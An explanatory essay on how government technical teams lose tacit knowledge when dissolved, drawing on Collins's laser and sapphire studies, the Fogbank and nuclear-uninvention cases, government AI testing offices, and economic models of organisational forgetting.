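# Loss of tacit knowledge when government technical teams are dissolved

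## What do experts know that their documents leave out?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot, and that they pass on through shared work. Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, numbers, drawings or code, which anyone can store and copy without its author. Government technical teams depend on both. A flood forecasting unit, for example, has models and manuals, but also people who know which river gauge reads high after a frost. When a government closes such a team, breaks it up, moves it to another city or loses most of its staff, the manuals stay but most of the people leave. Dissolution here means any of these events, including those in which the office keeps its name but the shared work ends. How much a government loses depends first on how much of the know-how was written down.

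The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that he could say he knew how to cycle and swim, but not how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He argued that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are vague or ignorant about what they merely rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist watching the road, for example, relies on small shifts of weight.

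Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean either that nobody can put the whole of a skill into words at one time, or that parts of it can never be put into words at all. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, allow for both possibilities in their definition, which Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*: tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and so is hard to pass on in documents or computer files. Staff in an office that is about to close can spend their last weeks writing down what nobody had got round to recording, but they cannot do this for a skill that cannot be put into words.

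### Building a laser from the literature

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

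The device suited the purpose. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also unmistakable. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had the technique, by visiting it, telephoning it or taking on one of its people. Four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. One visit was often not enough, and groups that went home and failed then telephoned or went back.

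Some gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other gaps arose because the builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so the electrodes did not need such precision. Collins thought better contact between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

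Collins told Physics Today that a physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) too high for the laser to fire. Physicists who had visited a working laboratory copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and in the early days some of them did so without knowing why it mattered.

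Thornton objects that this is not a case of knowledge, because if nobody knew that the wire had to be short, then the short wire was a by-product of copying. The objection seems philosophically fair, but it does little to help an office that is losing its staff, because a habit nobody has noticed is even less likely to appear in a handover note than one somebody has noticed.

More detailed documents helped, but only partly. One later article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a machining tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. Collins found that an American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

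Collins studied one device in a small number of laboratories, and he did not claim that written sources could never suffice. A laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced design. The study does give good evidence that copying the laser from written sources was much harder than the physicists expected, even with a published literature and a modest piece of equipment.

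### Which kinds can documents rescue?

Collins came to think that he had treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates them into relational, somatic and collective, and the prospects for documenting each are quite different.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* explains that it stays unwritten because someone is keeping a secret or because the expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort. Carrigan gives another example, from an Iranian programme to build centrifuges. The machines kept destroying themselves until engineers worked out that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. An instruction to wear fabric gloves would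 have prevented the failures.

This kind of knowledge can be written down, but somebody has to ask the right question while the expert is still there to answer. Collins regards it as the least interesting kind in theory. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, gives it more attention because secrets and similar cases show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. For a team facing closure, it is probably the most important kind because it is the one kind that a few weeks of writing can help preserve.

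Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Scientists can sometimes explain it. In Polanyi's formula for cycling, which Thornton reproduces, a rider leaning at an angle α must steer towards that side along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by following that formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, so Collins counts somatic knowledge as something that people can make explicit in principle. Thornton replies that a rule for a robot does not change how a human rider knows how to ride.

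In a handover, a written account of a bodily skill is useful if engineers can build the skill into a machine. Otherwise, the successor has to practise. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

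Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part. The standard example is the rules of a language, and another is the give and take of cycling in traffic. Collins writes that machines could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He does not think anyone will make such knowledge explicit by building step by step on what is known now, though he allows that some future genius might. Because documents do not preserve this knowledge, newcomers have to learn it by working among people who have it, which requires that enough of those people are still working together.

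In practice the three kinds come mixed and feel alike to the person who lacks them, so they are hard to sort, as a second case shows. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire crystals. (The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly a vibration dies away.) No group elsewhere had got past about 50 million. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) followed a group at Glasgow University that finally measured more than 100 million in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian physicist.

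The Glasgow physicists learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. They also learned to spend half as long pumping air out of the chamber on trial runs, so that they could fit in more of them. Above all, they learned patience. They would once have accepted a figure that came out the same all morning, but the Russian visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days. The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian figures long before they could reproduce them, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked, a reason for confidence that people who inherit only the results do not have.

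### How researchers detect tacit knowledge

People cannot list knowledge they are unable to put into words, so researchers infer this tacit knowledge in one of two ways.

Observers can watch experts at work and note where they rely on judgement that they cannot reduce to rules. According to Dennis, nuclear weapons designers use the word "judgment" for their sense of what a small design change will do. But this evidence rests largely on what experts report about themselves. An expert's inability to state a rule does not show that no rule exists, and some of what passes for judgement may be habit. Experts also gain from seeming irreplaceable. Dennis recounts that Polanyi used the idea of tacit knowledge politically, to argue that governments had no business planning scientists' research if only practising scientists could possess such knowledge.

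The alternative is to see whether outsiders can repeat the work from instructions, as with the laser. This is better evidence because it does not depend on the experts' opinion of themselves. But a copy can fail for other reasons. Collins mentions clumsiness and the wrong equipment or specimens. In the sapphire story, the Glasgow group spent three weeks on a crystal their Russian colleague had left them, tried twenty different suspensions, and never got past about 20 million. The Russian then checked his notebooks and found the crystal was not as good as he had said.

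The original result may also be wrong. Nobody had to worry about that with the laser, but Collins told Physics Today that the gravitational-wave detectors of the early 1970s were different because physicists were still arguing over whether a working detector should detect anything. In those conditions, a failed repetition couldn't settle whether the original result was right. Collins and Evans argue more generally in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists need tacit knowledge even to agree on whether an experiment counts as a successful replication.

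Neither method separates knowledge that nobody wrote down from knowledge that nobody could have written down. Repetition may also help with that. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and found that the work made them think about what counts as the same experiment and what part skill and experience play in it. A trial repetition before the original team leaves could therefore reveal some of the missing steps, as well as the fact that steps are missing.

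Some of what a team knows is more about other experts than about its own craft. The sociologist Benjamin Sims uses the term "transactional knowledge" for knowing how to work and bargain with experts in another field whose knowledge one does not share. For example, after commissioning a few chemistry tests, an official who is not a chemist still knows very little chemistry, but knows how to word a request so that chemists can act on it, how long they will really need, and when a polite reservation means they think the plan will fail. A successor who receives the file gets the chemists' names and telephone numbers, but not this knowledge.

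### What a government AI testing team does

Teams that test advanced AI models for governments are only a few years old, and two of them matter most here. The American one, which has been renamed twice but not abolished, began as the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). President Trump then signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 29 September 2026). By 12 October the office had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI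 testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its annual budget is roughly eight times the American office's $10 million, based on figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Both bodies carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation starts with choosing a risk. When the US office and the company Scale AI agreed to build tests together, the government chose chemistry, a Scale executive says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The team then has to turn a general worry into something it can measure, which in this case was "uplift", the help a model gives users beyond what they already know.

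For the tasks, experts put together 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions stay private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they test.

The team also needs access to the model it is testing. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US office evaluated in April 2026, according to NIST. But testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, so the tasks that the Commerce Department gave the office in 2025, as listed by SSTI, include making voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

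To bring out a model's full ability, testers try different prompts, give it tools and more computing power, and sometimes train it further. This work, called elicitation, makes AI testing more like the gravitational-wave detector than the laser. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not get the best out of it, and they have no clear sign, like the laser's smoking wall, to distinguish the two. So they read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, looking for a broken tool, a refusal or a shortcut that would make the score misleading.

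Someone then has to interpret the results. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models on the chemistry questions. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best. Models often answered even when they had identified that a question might have a harmful use. Whether 67% should worry a government depends on which questions the models got right and what else someone would need to poison people. Scale's executive said the government had to do this analysis itself and make the policy decisions that followed.

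The team writes up its findings, sometimes for the public and sometimes only for officials and the developer. It may also write guidance for others based on its experience. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the US office's draft guide to evaluating uplift. The team also briefs the officials who have to act. Most of them have never read a transcript and will want to know how far they can rely on the result.

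## Can a lost government skill be rebuilt from records?

A government that has lost a technical team usually still has some of the team's papers, and years later somebody may have to repeat the work with little else to guide them. The United States was in that position in 2000 with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Fogbank's composition and manufacturing process are secret, so outsiders know much more about how officials managed the work than about the chemistry.

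### Remaking Fogbank

The fullest public account of the loss of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped at about the end of the Cold War. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from the defence news site The War Zone, dates the closure to 1989, after the last W76 warhead, while GAO puts it in the 1990s. Godsberg, in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, attributes it partly to the material's hazards. Y-12 then dismantled the production facility and kept only a pilot plant, which could make small quantities for tests.

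In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the stockpile, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for decades longer and decided to make Fogbank again. GAO found that NNSA had few records of the 1980s process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant and look into an alternative material that was easier to make.

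The new plant was due to open in March 2005 and opened about a year late. Nobody had built a new manufacturing plant at Y-12 for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA insisted on stricter ones late in the project. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and could only complain to headquarters.

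Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. After it resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. But they did less pilot plant work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA had dropped the alternative material almost at once. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and computer models were not yet good enough to prove that a substitute would behave the same way. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of an earlier warhead refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

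In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches of Fogbank were unusable. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the problem a priority for its laboratories and plants, and went back to the alternative material. It still finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target date.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the W76's nuclear components, explained the problem in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to the article, which The War Zone quotes, engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records because most of the people who had run it were no longer available. Modern cleaning removed an impurity that Fogbank needed to work as intended, and the original makers had never known that they depended on it. Once the engineers understood this, they changed the process to leave the impurity in.

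This resembles the short wire in the early lasers, which some builders copied without knowing why it mattered. Better record-keeping in the 1980s and interviews with retiring staff probably wouldn't have helped with the impurity, though better records would have helped with much else. Continuous production might have helped. If Y-12 had changed its cleaning methods while it was still making Fogbank, its staff could have compared the bad batch with a recent good one, and would have had only one recent change to suspect. The engineers who restarted production instead had a new building, new equipment, new colleagues and new cleaning methods.

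### Was the recipe lost?

GAO concluded that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in August 2009, writing that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", in a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA said that the government had closed one plant, that it had to create another from scratch, and that difficulties should be expected with a complex material. It admitted that retirements had made the job harder.

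The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) took GAO's findings to mean that poor planning and incompetence at NNSA were at least as much to blame for the problems with Fogbank as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further and argued that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank production some emphasis.

All of them had something at stake. NNSA had its reputation to protect. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complained that supporters of a new generation of warheads had used Fogbank to argue that refurbishing the old ones would not work in the long run. Opponents of new warheads had reason to prefer bad management as the explanation, since better managers could fix it.

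Lost knowledge explains why NNSA expected to need two years to perfect a process that Y-12 had already used, and why the material still came out wrong once the new plant was running. NNSA's denial fits the fact that engineers rebuilt the process from old papers and were making good Fogbank by spring 2008, about a year after the failure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a recipe. Some account of the steps had survived, but full instructions for making working Fogbank had never existed, because the original makers did not know about the impurity.

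Bad management best explains the length of the delay. GAO pointed out that the plant opened a year late and the programme then ran a year late. Opening on time would not have restored the missing impurity, but it would probably have let the engineers find the problem sooner, while they still had time to solve it. The loss of know-how made a long period of relearning necessary, and poor management used up much of the time set aside for it.

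Later events give the critics some support. GAO closed two of its recommendations as not implemented, one on realistic schedules and one on coordinating new plants with the warheads that need them. It also found the same scheduling problem in several later programmes. Those programmes are an imperfect comparison, however, because NNSA also has to restart other old production. The War Zone quotes a GAO director telling Congress in 2020 that future weapons would need some explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993.

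In the same 2009 audit, GAO describes a case in which engineers worked to a written requirement without knowing that it was obsolete. NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb and testing it against military requirements written in the 1960s. A plastic that it had hoped to reuse failed under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one, without success. The military no longer used the bomb in those conditions, but it took two years to tell NNSA and another two to change the requirement. NNSA then returned to the original plastic. It no longer made the material, so it salvaged some from bombs that it was taking apart.

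### What relearning cost

According to GAO, the Fogbank problems caused a one-year delay and a $69 million budget overrun. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems, $23 million on the alternative material and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, ready to start.

NNSA spent only the $22 million directly on getting Fogbank right. The alternative material was a backup, and by August 2009 NNSA had no plans to use it in the W76. Part of the Pantex money went to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble because NNSA had lost the know-how to make Fogbank.

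These figures understate the total cost because they exclude what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant and on practice in the pilot plant. They are also only about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 refurbishment to cost. The delay probably mattered more. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads and wait until April 2009 to start exchanging those warheads for refurbished ones, while NNSA had to plan for faster production to catch up. A critic blamed Fogbank for further delays in 2009, but Lewis was very sceptical of this claim in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, and NNSA denied it.

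None of this proves that closing the original plant was a mistake. GAO did not estimate what it would have cost to keep a small team making Fogbank through the 1990s. According to NNSA, the decision to close the plant came before anyone had planned to refurbish the W76.

### The uninvention argument

Fogbank is only one material, but MacKenzie and Spinardi had already made a similar argument about nuclear weapons as a whole in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

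MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that explicit knowledge will survive in textbooks and widely copied reports, short of a social catastrophe, but that skills decay without practice and are lost if designers retire without training successors. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a government would still have diagrams and instructions but would have to reinvent much of the rest. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this to going through the original invention again.

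The full evidence is in MacKenzie's reprint in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Less than three years after its first plans, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

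MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five countries to build a nuclear bomb do not show the later ones taking much less time than the inventors. If documents were enough, a country with a description of a working bomb should have been much faster.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Significant contact with an earlier successful team | Began by copying an earlier design |
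|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet team set out to copy the first American bomb. It had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, which officials thought was a lot, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work.

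Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". But the mission had not taken part in everything the laboratory did, and its members often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them were working on the weapon.

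The United States had a similar experience when it opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. Livermore's staff could consult the data and drawings from Los Alamos, but relations between the laboratories were poor and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in 1953, failed, and they had no success until 1955. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, which weakens the case as evidence that records are not enough.

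Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came later, when governments could buy much of the equipment that earlier teams had to invent. Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly and acquired machines and computer programs from abroad, but it had not built a weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed what may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

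### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, which they checked against past nuclear tests. They insisted the programs still left out important physics. A prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's actual explosive power counted as "pretty good".

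The designers relied on judgement for the rest. They said a newcomer with the right scientific background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

Production also required judgement. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, factory staff often could not tell from the specifications whether it mattered, so they asked a designer. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. Twelve years before the Fogbank batches failed, MacKenzie and Spinardi quoted one admission about the paperwork for production: "We have never known enough about every detail".

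A three-year pause in American nuclear testing, which began in 1958, gave some idea of what happens when experts cannot practise. Interviewees recalled that designers came to trust their computer programs more during the pause, especially as some of the senior staff left. After it ended, a test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. The designers had become more confident without becoming more accurate, and they could discover this only by testing. A team that is losing its judgement may therefore be slow to notice.

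MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their argument. Most of the countries had to produce nuclear material as well as design a bomb, so the dates in the table do not show how long the design alone took. As far as they could tell, every country that followed the United States succeeded in its first test, which counts against a strong version of their argument. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out a quicker route to a crude weapon.

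They also accepted that people who repeat an invention have advantages over the inventors. Those people can learn from related industries, and knowing that the task is possible encourages them to persist. With Fogbank, that knowledge also did some harm, since NNSA neglected the alternative partly because it was confident it could repeat its earlier success.

A government that gave up nuclear weapons for two generations could probably build them again, but it would need far more time and many more people than it would expect from its archives.

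### Sims's reply

Benjamin Sims, the sociologist who coined "transactional knowledge", replied to the uninvention argument in 2007, fifteen years after the United States stopped underground nuclear testing. Sims argued that the knowledge behind nuclear weapons was spread over many specialties, so it did not depend on a few dozen designers. The laboratories had also adopted new practices that created new knowledge. When designers and engineers worked together on a later project, they relearned how to collaborate.

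An organisation that has lost one skill may since have gained another that makes the loss less serious, and Fogbank provides some evidence of this. In 2000, computer models could not show conclusively that the alternative material would do the same job. According to GAO, the models had improved enough by 2007 for NNSA to take the alternative seriously.

Spreading knowledge over many specialties protects an organisation against losing any one group of experts, as long as the others can manage without them. But a warhead needs all its parts, and the loss of the few people who could make one material held up the whole W76 programme for a year. The British scientists had a related problem after the war, since together they had seen much of Los Alamos but not all of it.

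Sims's point about relearning is more encouraging for a team that has stopped doing a particular kind of work than for one that no longer exists. The weapons laboratories had stopped testing but had not closed, so when the later project began they still employed designers and engineers who could get used to each other again. At Y-12, by contrast, NNSA and its contractor had little recent experience of building a plant together, and their argument about safety rules helped delay the new one.

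*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. On that view, a country that keeps its laboratories and factories running has a good chance of recovering a lapsed skill, even if many of the people who had it have left.

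### The Rocky Flats archive

Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores, or "pits", in today's American warheads, left many more records. It operated from 1952 until 1989, when it shut down after a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of data, reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings that went into a vault in Denver and were nearly forgotten.

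Los Alamos later recovered these records, which gave its engineers the kind of detail that NNSA lacked for Fogbank. Notebooks and welding procedures are more useful for rebuilding a skill than finished reports because they are closer to what people did from day to day. The laboratory was producing pits for the stockpile by 2007 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, 2007).

Los Alamos succeeded partly because its staff already had experience with plutonium. The laboratory had worked with it since the 1940s, so its staff could fill in some of what the writers of another plant's procedures had taken for granted. Nobody had that advantage with Fogbank, because almost everyone who had made it was gone. The same records would have been much less useful to a laboratory that had never handled plutonium, and useless if everyone had forgotten where they were.

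## How fast do organisations forget when people leave?

Years had passed since anyone had made Fogbank in quantity when NNSA wanted it again, so the case does not show how quickly the know-how was lost. Economists have tried to measure the speed in shipyards and aircraft factories, where they can count the products and the hours workers spend on each. They use the term "organisational forgetting" for a decline over time in what an organisation can do, whether because people leave, skills go unused or records disappear.

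### The forgetting model

Research on organisational forgetting grew out of work on learning. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft factories needed less labour per plane as they built more planes, and engineers came to expect a saving of about 20 percent each time a factory's total output doubled. This learning curve treats old and recent production as equally useful. The economist Benkard doubts this in *Learning and Forgetting*. Boeing built 747s rapidly in the early 1970s, but few of the workers from that time were likely to still be there in the 1990s, so recent production probably mattered more to its costs.

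Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used a model in which old experience fades:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t) is the experience it gains that month, usually measured as the number of units it finishes. λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's stock that the organisation keeps. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and the model becomes the ordinary learning curve.

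Suppose a shipyard has a stock of 100 and then stops work, so q(t) is zero. At λ = 0.75, it has 75 left after one month, about 56 after two and about 3 after a year. At λ = 0.95, it has 95 left after one month and about 54 after a year. It loses half the stock in just under two and a half months at 0.75, and in about thirteen and a half months at 0.95.

A yard that keeps working builds up knowledge only until it forgets as much each month as it learns. At a steady monthly output of q, its knowledge K levels off at q/(1 − λ), where λ is the share retained from one month to the next. That is four months' output at λ = 0.75 and twenty months' at λ = 0.95. If forgetting is fast, the yard depends mostly on its recent work, however long its history.

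K measures experience, and ability falls more slowly than K does. Economists usually assume that the labour needed for each unit is proportional to K raised to a negative power. Benkard estimated that power at about −0.63 for one airliner, so a factory that lost half its stock of experience would need about 55 percent more labour per plane.

### Ships and airliners

Argote and colleagues studied Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly". According to Benkard, this study and a later one of service franchises estimated λ, the share of knowledge retained from one period to the next, at between 0.75 and 0.85.

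Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were much lower than the original study's and "may well be zero". The writer Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month and the original study's at 15 to 25 percent.

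Benkard's data came from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and had complete labour figures for 238 of them. Airlines' orders were so uneven that output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. This variation helps because learning and forgetting are very hard to separate when production is steady. Benkard points out that the same figures might fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting.

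The first 112 planes followed an ordinary learning curve. Number 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980, when Lockheed had increased production again after a slump. Benkard looked at several explanations, including a strike in 1977, but none fitted well. Adding λ to the model removed more than three-quarters of the error that the ordinary learning curve had left. The estimate of λ was 0.952, or 0.960 after Benkard also allowed for a new version of the plane.

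That new version, the L-1011-500, had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Lockheed built it in the same plants, and towards the end on the same production line, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience with one version carried over to the other. The first L-1011-500 needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the older type would have.

| Study | Product | λ per month | Stock left after a year without production |
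|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 48 to 69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 0.952 to 0.960 | 55 to 61% |

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers cannot observe organisational forgetting directly. They infer it when a product takes more labour than the learning curve predicts, so anything else that raises labour can look like forgetting. For example, a shipyard that switched to an unfamiliar type of ship could need more labour even if it had forgotten nothing. Thompson's archive data made it possible to control for such changes. Benkard's two estimates differ for a similar reason. Forgetting appeared slightly faster when the model did not include the difficulty of introducing the L-1011-500.

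Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think Benkard still left too much out. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, summarises their work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what could disrupt an assembly line. Parts ran short and workers went on strike. Airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes wanted replacement parts, which the company might have to take out of unfinished planes. When the three economists included these disruptions in a model, it matched the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. The same model left forgetting with a much smaller role on the L-1011, but that result is less certain because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a proxy.

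The original Liberty ship estimates now look much too high, since Thompson studied the same shipyards with better data. Benkard's figure of about 4 percent a month may also be too high, but it is close to the rates Hidalgo attributes to Thompson. An industrial organisation that pauses for a year and then resumes with much the same people probably keeps well over half its experience.

### Departures or disuse?

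λ combines two kinds of loss. Experienced people may have left, or those who stayed may be out of practice. The difference matters because a team that is only out of practice can relearn, as the weapons laboratories did.

Benkard thought Lockheed probably lost knowledge both because workers forgot tasks and because of staff turnover. Workers could spend up to four weeks on a single assembly, so they repeated some tasks rarely and had time to forget them. A union agreement also multiplied the effect of every departure, because senior workers could move into better jobs when these became vacant and take the jobs of junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could therefore move as many as ten people within the company, each of whom had to learn a new job. Benkard had data on planes, not individual workers, so could not measure how much each cause contributed.

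Argote and colleagues accounted for hiring and firing in the shipyards and concluded that it did not contribute significantly to the decline. But this is weak evidence that departures are harmless, because in a simple count, losing a foreman with years of experience counts the same as losing a recruit in the first week.

Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their workforces to separate the effects of staff turnover from those of individual skill decay. They found organisational forgetting, caused in part by sizeable skill decay, so a company can lose some ability even if all its crews stay.

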